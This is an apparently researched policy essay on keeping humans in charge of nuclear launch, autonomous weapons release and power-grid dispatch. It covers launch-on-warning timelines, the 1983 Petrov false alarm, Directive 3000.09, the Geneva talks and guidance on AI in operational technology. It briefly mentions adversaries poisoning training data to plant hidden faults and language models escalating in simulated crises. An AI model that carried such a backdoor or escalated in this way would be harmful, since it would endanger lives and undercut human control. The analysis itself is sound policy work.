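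Sending the order and firing the missiles takes three or four minutes, so with warheads due at minute 30 the president must decide by about minute 26. The radars report at about minute 10. In the roughly fifteen minutes between, officers must also assess the data, find the president, connect his advisers and brief him, which leaves him less time to decide. If the attack comes from a submarine near the coast, with a flight time of fifteen minutes, he must decide by about minute 11.

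Estimates of how much time the president would have left to decide vary. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give him less than ten minutes. Blair put it at six minutes or less in some situations, and Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because the analysts assume different lengths of time for the assessment. Even ten minutes is very little time for a decision that could kill millions of people.

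The procedure also pressures the president to launch. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said the military had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived (quoted by Blair). Insiders call this "jamming" the president. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning, but according to Blair, exercises still featured jamming in 2018. Blair had earlier compared the whole process, in both Russia and the United States, to "going to war by checklist". Blair (2007) thought much of it was quasi-automatic even though people carried out every step.

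Defenders of the system point out that nothing obliges a president to launch. They also argue that enough American forces would survive an attack to retaliate later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, concluded that the ability to launch promptly helps deter an attack and is worth keeping, but accepted that a short deadline raises the risk of a mistake.

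Both sides can be right. A president may be free to wait and still find it very hard to do so when every officer on the call has practised acting without delay. The deadline comes from the launch posture, not from the act of authorising. If a president decided to use nuclear weapons without an incoming attack, the procedure would be much the same but without the deadline. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that the command centre would then ask questions and call in advisers.

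### Russia, China and India

According to Blair, Russia also plans to launch on warning and has automated more of the execute stage. He described command posts near Moscow that can fire missiles directly from silos as far away as Siberia within seconds. If he is right, Russia has removed the silo crew, who could have objected or noticed something odd. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists receiving data on missile launches among the steps that bear on nuclear use.

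China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States suspects it of moving towards launch on warning, partly because it has built many new silos. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. China is also building the radars and satellites it would need for this. Launch on warning is compatible with a no-first-use promise only if the warning is true, because a country that responds to a false warning has used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

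In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority, advised by an executive council, can authorise nuclear use. India has a no-first-use policy, but it has begun to put its Agni missiles in canisters, which would allow crews to fit the warheads in advance. Some analysts see this as a step towards launch on warning.

The time leaders have to decide depends as much on distance as on procedure. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead, which is too little time for leaders to confer. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI.

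### Where AI could enter

Proposals for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) mostly concern strategic warning, targeting and decision support. The table compares them with the decision chain and the governments' promises. "Lima" is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and "the American promise" is the broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing that decision.

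| Stage | What machines do now | What AI might do | Would the promises forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spot and track launches, with operators watching | Discard false tracks, find faulty sensors | Lima: no. American promise: only if nobody is involved |
| Assess | Combine and display sensor data | Estimate whether an attack is real | Lima: no. American promise: only if nobody is involved |
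| Recommend | Model targets and weapon effects | Choose targets, draft and rank options | Lima: no. American promise: only if nobody is involved |
| Authorise | Generate the president's identity code | Nothing that anyone seriously proposes | Yes, if the machine decides |
| Execute | Carry the order, aim the missiles | Predict which parts will fail; in theory, fire without crews | Lima: no. American promise: only firing without a person |
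| Stop | Nothing once a missile has left | Nothing proposed | American promise covers ending nuclear use |

Some of this work has begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor starts behaving abnormally.

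The Pentagon also wants to connect NC3 to a wider command network for all its forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that this network has three tasks, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and that AI is central to "make sense". General Anthony Cotton, when he led Strategic Command, said that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no country has disclosed how it uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command.

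As Lin also observes, nobody serious wants a computer to make the launch decision itself. AI will probably appear at other stages, where much depends on what the person involved can see.

If software is used to screen out false tracks, operators can disagree with its assessments only if they see every track with the assessment beside it. Showing them only the tracks the software keeps would reduce false alarms but sometimes hide a real launch, and it might still satisfy the American promise.

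Whoever drafts the president's options limits his choice. Human planners already do this when they prepare the black book of strike options, but they work over months, with legal review. An AI system that drafted new options during a crisis would take minutes, and lawyers would have only minutes to check them.

### The false alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow. A computer there analysed satellite data for signs of a launch from American missile fields. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the system was supposed to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to respond.

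The alarm came during a tense month. On 1 September the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing all 269 people on board. When the alarm came, a siren went off and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. Petrov later told the BBC that he just sat there for a few seconds, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). The computer reported one missile, then four more.

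Petrov decided that the alarm was false. His main reason, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts, was that the United States would start a nuclear war with a huge barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, and no missiles came.

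The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as the heat of rocket engines. Engineers later dealt with the fault by checking the warnings against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's superiors questioned and reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook but did not punish him further, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

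Petrov had no authority to launch, though he is often described as a man who refused to. He worked at the assess stage, where he told his superiors that the computer's warning was false. It is unclear what they would have done if he had told them it was real, and the computer's warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. A promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons would have kept humans in the Soviet leaders' role, but not in Petrov's. The American, British and French wording would have applied to his role because it also covers informing the decision.

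His reasoning drew on things the sensors could not measure, such as how a superpower would probably start a war. Lin makes a related point about an American false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that combined the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Someone had to look outside the data to find the mistake. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The tape could imitate the satellites and the radars together, so agreement between them did not confirm an attack.

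Petrov's one good call does not show that people are reliable at judging missile warnings. His theory about American strategy was a guess, and another officer that night might have trusted the screen.

### How often would an alarm be real?

Petrov's doubt also had a statistical basis. Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The share of alarms that are real depends on three quantities:

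real share = (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + false-alarm rate)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and 10,000 false alarms. Of the 10,099 alarms, 99 would be real, or about 1%.

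Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold. There would be 1,000 false alarms and the same 99 real ones, so about 9% of alarms would be real. This is a big improvement, but a president who trusted the better system and fired would still be starting a nuclear war by mistake about ten times out of eleven.

By the same arithmetic, an alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis. If the daily chance of attack rises to one in a thousand, the original system, with no AI, would catch 990 real attacks and give 100 false alarms over a million days, so about 91% of its alarms would be real. Because this increase comes from the higher chance of attack and not from any improvement in the system, a president deciding how far to believe an alarm needs a sense of the political situation at least as much as a better sensor.

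That sense is hard to quantify, and people could easily get it wrong. The crisis figure also depends on false alarms staying as rare as in peacetime. If more missile tests, cyberattacks and nervous operators made them ten times as common, an alarm during the crisis would be real only about half the time.

A second, independent sensor helps more than a modest improvement to the first. In the calm-period example, adding a radar that confirms 99% of real attacks but also 1% of false alarms would leave about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. A confirmed alarm would then be real about half the time, compared with 9% after the tenfold improvement. But this only works if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Software that combined their data before anyone saw it could introduce a fault that affected both, which would remove much of the benefit.

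### More time or new errors?

The case for AI is that it could give back some of those lost minutes. Software can sort through satellite and radar data much faster than people, and if it finds a faulty sensor at minute 3, officers may not have to wake the president. The need for such help has grown. Blair wrote that there were more missile launches to track than in the Cold War. He also wrote that reports of ambiguous launches had reached presidents several times in about a decade, while the close calls of the Cold War never had. Chambers and colleagues recommended earlier warning of an adversary's preparations, so that deliberation could start before any missile flew, and better tools for showing a president what was happening.

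AI can shorten only the part of the thirty minutes that people spend processing and passing on information, which is probably a few minutes. It cannot make a radar detect missiles beyond the horizon or make a missile fly more slowly. A few extra minutes would matter to a president who has six, but somebody has to choose to give them to him, and militaries that value speed may prefer to respond sooner. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) predicts that AI-enabled warfare will reduce the time for human judgement overall, because an enemy's forces will be moving faster too.

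The case against using AI to warn of attacks is that it could make errors people could not see or explain. An engineer can, at least in principle, follow the steps an ordinary program takes from input to output. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so an officer who asked why it had reported an attack might get no useful answer. Petrov could doubt his computer partly because he knew something about its weaknesses. An enemy could also corrupt the training data to plant a fault that stayed hidden until it was needed.

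There is also very little data to train or test such a system on. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed country, and serious false alarms are few. Developers can use test launches and simulations, but a simulated attack includes only what its designers thought of, and Soviet designers had not anticipated the sunlit clouds that caused the 1983 false alarm. Nobody could confirm from experience that false alarms had fallen from one in 10,000 days to one in 100,000, because at the lower rate they would come about 274 years apart on average. Another problem with language models is that some have escalated in simulated crises.

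These objections are much stronger against some uses than others. A program that combines data from every sensor into a single probability of attack could do a lot of harm if it is wrong, because its user has no separate evidence to check it against. A mistaken warning about a failing sensor can do little harm if the program leaves the original data on the screen. Lin similarly favours uses that leave time for human review and that operators can isolate if they fail.

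He also argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command without considering the country's nuclear posture. Under launch on warning, a president must decide before the warheads land, which leaves perhaps ten minutes to discover a hidden software error. If the president can wait, the error becomes clear when nothing explodes. Blair wanted the United States to get rid of its silo missiles and rely on submarines, which can wait for months. This would give a president far more time than any AI system could. Chambers and colleagues rejected giving up prompt launch because they thought an adversary might be more willing to strike if it knew that the United States had to wait.

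## Must a person authorise the release of other weapons?

No treaty requires a person to authorise each weapon release. Under the general laws of war, whoever plans or decides on any attack must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, but those laws do not specify whether a person must choose the target. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, and they do not require a person to do so either.

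### Directive 3000.09

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to ensure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force.

This rule is mainly about design and does not specify what the judgement must be about. An officer might judge that a particular tank is a lawful target, or only that it is reasonable to send a drone into an area to search for tanks on its own. American officials have called the word "appropriate" deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version of the directive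 makes clear what an appropriate level is. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision.

The directive relies instead on a review of each new type of weapon. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human help. Such a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development starts. Before the forces can field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the expected surroundings requires a new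 review.

People authorise autonomous weapons, but they may do so years before anyone fires one, and for a whole class of future attacks. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. The Congressional Research Service adds that trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily.

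Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if an operator supervises them while they defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against sudden or massed attack, but they may target only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That exemption is harder to justify, because no crew will die if a person takes too long to respond. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

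Senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as the Harvard clinic notes. Congress has since required the defense secretary to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason for it and how long it should last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This lets Congress object, but only after the waiver has taken effect.

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the same memorandum told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week later about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He feared that weaker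 safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had rushed into service. An ally might then close its bases to American forces.

Updating safety tests every year makes sense when the technology changes this fast. But if the required amount of human judgement also changes with what AI can do, the directive is a judgement about current technology and does not reserve the decision for humans. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. In September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent reported on the next steps in December (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

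### Why some defensive weapons fire by themselves

American warships have carried an autonomous weapon, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against an incoming missile. Its radar finds the missile, and its computer works out from the speed and course whether the ship is in danger. If so, in automatic mode, the gun aims and fires without a person's authorisation.

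The reason is time. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in five seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound takes just over two. A sailor who had to notice the track, make sense of it and press a button would use most of that time. So the crew decides in advance whether to switch the gun to automatic, and after that a person can only stop it.

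A crew takes a risk whether it leaves the Phalanx gun off or on. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still in range, so the mistake was human. But he made it when he released the gun, and he had no separate chance to approve the aircraft as a target.

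Most navies accept this trade because the conditions are favourable. Very little else over the open sea looks like a missile heading for the ship at 300 metres a second. The gun can reach only a small area, a missile has nobody on board, and the crew can switch the gun off once the danger has passed. A drone searching for soldiers in a town meets none of these conditions.

### Where to draw the line

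Suppose an army gives a drone thirty minutes to destroy enemy howitzers inside a square five kilometres across. Governments and campaigners have proposed three main ways to limit what the drone may do by itself. The first is to require a person to approve each strike. The second is to require a person to approve the mission, with limits on the type of target, the area and the time. The third is to leave most missions unrestricted but ban machines from choosing human beings as targets.

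| Rule | What a person decides | Phalanx in automatic mode | The drone, if jamming cuts its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each strike | Whether to hit this howitzer now | Forbidden | Must leave any howitzer that nobody has approved |
| Approve a mission within limits | What to attack, where and for how long | Allowed | May attack any howitzer in the square until time runs out |
| No machine chooses human targets | Any attack aimed at people | Allowed against missiles | May attack howitzers, but not soldiers |

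Only a requirement that a person approve each strike fully reserves the release decision for humans. It puts a human in the loop at the authorise stage, but it would outlaw the Phalanx unless it made an exception for defence.

Approving a mission is like giving an instruction to pay any invoice under £5,000 that matches an order. Its value depends entirely on the limits. A mission of thirty minutes over a field that an officer has just looked at leaves the machine little to decide, while a week over a whole province leaves it nearly everything. In both cases, the officer could truthfully say that a person had authorised the mission. A useful rule would therefore need numerical limits on time and area, which Directive 3000.09 does not give.

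The ban on human targets is easier to state, and it would not affect missile defence. It covers the cases that trouble people most, in which software classifies somebody as a combatant from a camera image. But several soldiers usually stand around a howitzer, and a drone that aims at the gun will kill them. If the rule allows such attacks, it protects soldiers only when they are away from their equipment, but otherwise it forbids most attacks on an army.

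These rules can be combined. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all others. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, also wants to ban machines that target people and to require meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons. Combining the rules seems better than relying on any one of them, because a ban on targeting people still applies if a commander sets the mission limits too loosely, and the limits also restrain drones that are only allowed to attack equipment.

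### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

By September 2025 the experts had a draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a debate about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", after which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The experts could not start negotiating themselves, because they had been instructed to formulate "elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". Their chair reminded them of this when opening the second session of 2026, according to a transcript published by the United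 Nations (2026).

The treaty's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide on negotiations. Most governments there wanted binding rules, 98 of them by the middle of the week according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The leading proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened. The publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected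 to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer included the prohibitions.

The parties adopted that version shortly before dawn on 21 November. They agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The talks made some progress, because the experts' earlier task was to list elements of an instrument and states must now draft the instrument itself. But states have not settled its legal force, and each can still veto the result.

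Russia did the most to prevent a stronger result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of filibustering. According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The United States also opposed a mandate for binding rules, but the same diplomats thought it was at least looking for a text that everyone could accept. It prefers to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control in Shenzhen that week, but were no more willing to accept a treaty.

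China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, but this may commit it to very little. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as, among other things, having no human control from start to finish and being impossible to switch off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch to almost any other would take it outside the description.

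The position of some European governments is unclear. In October, France and Germany joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate, but Bot Mutiny later listed them, with Britain, among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. The ICRC, which has no vote, warned during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

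Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says 15 months is enough to negotiate a treaty. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

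### Is this harder than reserving nuclear launch?

Many people expect a rule on conventional weapons to be harder to keep than one on nuclear launch, because armies fire far more conventional weapons, often faster and over jammed radio links, and because many more groups have them. The war in Ukraine helps show which of these reasons are stronger.

The number of decisions is less of an obstacle to human authorisation than it seems. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, with help from the Maven targeting system, and the military reportedly aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, about 167 officers would have to work at once, or some 500 in three shifts, which a large military could supply. Ukraine has kept people in control of weapons on a much larger scale. It built well over a million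 small attack drones in 2024, and a human pilot steered nearly every one that flew. The number of decisions becomes a real problem when an army wants one person to command a hundred drones, but that problem results from the army's choice to use fewer people.

Speed matters for defence against missiles, but decisions to use conventional weapons are not always more urgent than decisions to use nuclear ones. An army can often take hours or days to decide whether to attack a bridge or a fuel depot, whereas a president under launch on warning may have less than ten minutes.

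Jamming is a much better reason. A nuclear order is a message of about 150 characters that has to arrive once, but the pilot of an attack drone needs live video and working controls until the drone reaches its target, and both armies along the Ukrainian front constantly jam those signals. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ten hits would then take about 12 to 15 drones instead of 50 to 100, an advantage no army at war will easily give up.

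But it may be able to get this without giving up human authorisation. In a common arrangement, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is worst. A person still authorises the strike, and the machine takes over only the execute stage. The pilot does lose the ability to stop the strike, for example if a child runs into the road or a soldier puts up his hands. Both armies have also flown drones on a long, thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the range and can snag, but it lets the pilot keep control to the end.

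The rule is harder to apply to longer attacks. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, launched from trucks deep inside Russia, to attack bombers at several air bases. Its security service said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated at their assigned targets. People had chosen those targets beforehand, so this was close to approving a mission within narrow limits. A drone that searches for its own targets leaves less of the decision to people. By November 2026 such drones had struck in a few places, but armies had not adopted them widely, according to activists cited by ABC News.

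The number of actors probably makes the biggest difference in the long run. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and building one takes rare material and large facilities. An armed group can buy a drone and a camera and download software that recognises vehicles, and it is unlikely to feel bound by anything agreed in Geneva. Its enemies will then want the same freedom. Governments under this pressure may still accept limits, though. Ukraine has as much reason as anyone to want better autonomous drones, and Bot Mutiny lists it among the states open to a new protocol.

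Leaders also give up more by agreeing that a person will approve every drone strike than by agreeing never to let a machine order a nuclear strike. A president has no wish to share the power to order a nuclear strike, so he loses little by promising not to, whereas requiring approval for every drone strike may lose a general some battles. That requirement therefore looks hard to sustain once jamming is heavy and the enemy has abandoned it. Limits on missions and a ban on targeting people would be a smaller military disadvantage and have a better chance of lasting.

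Some conventional strikes could still be subject to a rule as strict as the one for nuclear weapons. The bombers that Ukraine attacked can carry nuclear weapons, and under its published doctrine, Russia might respond with nuclear weapons to an attack that would disrupt its nuclear forces. India's missiles in May 2025 landed near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Strikes like these are rare and usually planned well in advance, and a mistaken one could start a nuclear war. Nuclear-armed states could agree that a named senior official must personally approve any attack on another's nuclear forces or command posts, which would restrict them very little on an ordinary battlefield.

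## Could the dispatch of electric power be reserved for humans?

Dispatch means deciding which power plants run, and at what output, so that supply matches demand. Machines already do most of it. People in control rooms set limits, and software chooses each plant's output within them. Reserving every dispatch decision for humans would mean removing automation that grids have relied on for decades. People could still make some of these decisions, depending mainly on how much time each one allows.

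### Four speeds

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value of 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. Voltage also has to stay within limits everywhere on the network. Grid operators control frequency and voltage on four timescales.

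Protective relays act the fastest. A relay measures the current and voltage at a line, transformer or plant, and opens a circuit breaker if they go outside set limits. This usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Relays are built to act this quickly because a short circuit can destroy equipment.

In automatic generation control, a central computer checks every few seconds how far the grid's frequency and its power flows to neighbouring grids are from their targets. It then signals certain plants to raise or lower their output slightly. If it does this every four seconds, it sends 900 rounds of signals an hour.

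Optimised dispatch is slower. In North American markets, software recalculates about every five minutes how much each plant should produce. In much of Europe, generators plan their own output through the market, and the grid operator adjusts it when necessary.

Commitment, the decision about which plants to start, happens mostly the day before. A large gas or coal plant can take hours to heat up, so an operator who finds at noon that the grid needs one may get no power from it until evening.

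| Layer | Time available | Decision | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Under a tenth of a second | Whether to disconnect a line or plant | Choose the settings in advance |
| Automatic generation control | A few seconds | Small changes in output | Choose the plants and limits, or switch it off |
| Optimised dispatch | About five minutes | The output of every plant | Change the limits, override a plant, approve or reject the whole solution |
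| Commitment | Hours | Which plants to start | Decide plant by plant |

A person can make the commitment decision, but in the two fastest layers people can only set limits. Five-minute dispatch falls in between. It runs 288 times a day, and each time an operator can look at a summary of the solution but doesn't have time to consider hundreds of separate outputs.

### Dispatch with two plants

The dispatch software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading anything. For two plants with outputs g₁ and g₂, in megawatts (MW), and costs c₁ and c₂ per megawatt-hour, the problem is:

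minimise c₁g₁ + c₂g₂

subject to g₁ + g₂ = demand, each output between zero and the plant's capacity, and the flow on each line no higher than its limit

Suppose a city needs 700 MW. A distant plant can supply up to 600 MW at £20 per megawatt-hour, and a plant in the city can supply up to 500 MW at £50. If the line from the distant plant could carry any amount, it would be cheapest to take 600 MW from the distant plant and 100 MW from the city plant, which would cost £17,000 an hour.

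But the line can safely carry only 400 MW. The best solution is now 400 MW from the distant plant and 300 MW from the city plant, which costs £23,000 an hour. Taking less power from the distant plant would replace power at £20 per MWh with power at £50, and taking more would overload the line.

An operator can change this result without choosing any plant's output. If a storm is coming, she might lower the line's limit to 300 MW so that the city loses less power if the line fails. The software would then take 300 MW from the distant plant and 400 MW from the city plant, which raises the cost by £3,000 to £26,000 an hour. Whether the lower limit is worth the extra money depends on how likely the line is to fail and how bad a blackout would be, and the cost formula includes neither.

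A real grid has hundreds of plants and thousands of lines, and it must keep running if any one of them suddenly fails. Nobody could work out the cheapest dispatch by hand in five minutes. Checking a proposed dispatch is much easier, because a simple program can add up the outputs and compare the flows with the limits. If an AI system proposed a dispatch that overloaded a line, ordinary software could reject it. This makes dispatch a safer use of AI than missile warning, where no comparable check exists.

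The check would not catch a mistake in the inputs. If an AI forecast put the city's demand at 650 MW instead of 700 MW, the software would find a valid schedule for 650 MW, and other plants would have to make up the missing 50 MW at short notice.

### Who is in charge now

In North America, reliability coordinators oversee large regions, balancing authorities match supply to demand, and transmission operators run the lines. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the American energy laboratory NLR, includes a diagram of how they fit together. The mandatory standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require them to staff their real-time desks with certified system operators, who have the authority to order changes to plants and lines and, if necessary, to cut off customers.

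A 2017 EU regulation requires each national grid operator to train and certify the employees in charge of real-time operation. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of some AI used in electricity supply.

These rules put a qualified person in charge but don't require them to make each decision. For most of what the software does, the operator is on the loop. NERC's cybersecurity standards don't settle the matter either. According to a blog post on Energy Central, a power industry website, they contain nothing for or against AI because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important.

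Since 2025, grid operators and officials have mostly described AI as an adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says that machine learning can give its operators real-time recommendations so that they decide faster and with better information. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators, but also to "manage grid operations". That phrase could cover much more than advice.

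California's grid operator already uses AI for the routine work of processing outages. OATI, a software company that promotes such systems, says this now takes 15 minutes or less instead of six hours.

A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warned in 2024 that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI affects the grid. An audit of New York utilities identified their "growing dependency" on AI as a risk, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

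### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies tell infrastructure owners to "limit active control" of such equipment by AI when no human is in the loop. They add that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

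This comes close to proposing that AI not dispatch power by itself, but it is too vague to reserve the decision for humans, since "limit" allows some control without a person. The advice is also voluntary, and it covers every kind of industrial plant without singling out dispatch. One of the agencies' main reasons is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that reason would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough.

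Their other reasons for adding a person are safety and latency, the delay before a system responds. But a person will usually be slower than the software, so latency makes more sense as a reason to keep AI out of the fastest layers and leave them to simpler automation.

The agencies use a definition of AI from American law that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Ordinary dispatch software would fit that definition, so the agencies focus their advice on machine learning, language models and AI agents. A rule that barred "AI" from dispatch would need a similarly narrow scope, or it would ban software that grids already use.

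The agencies' technical advice would be easier to enforce than their advice about human approval. They recommend sending data from the control network to the AI system without giving the system standing access to the network. An AI system outside the network could then recommend opening a breaker but could not open it, just as the building firm's agent could not pay a merchant without the code from the owner's device. The agencies also want any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

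One-way data flow would not help with AI already inside the control network. The agencies note that some modern industrial controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, and that manufacturers increasingly build AI into their devices.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after a failure that took less than 90 seconds, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains in *28 April 2025 Blackout* that EU rules require an expert panel to investigate a blackout on this scale.

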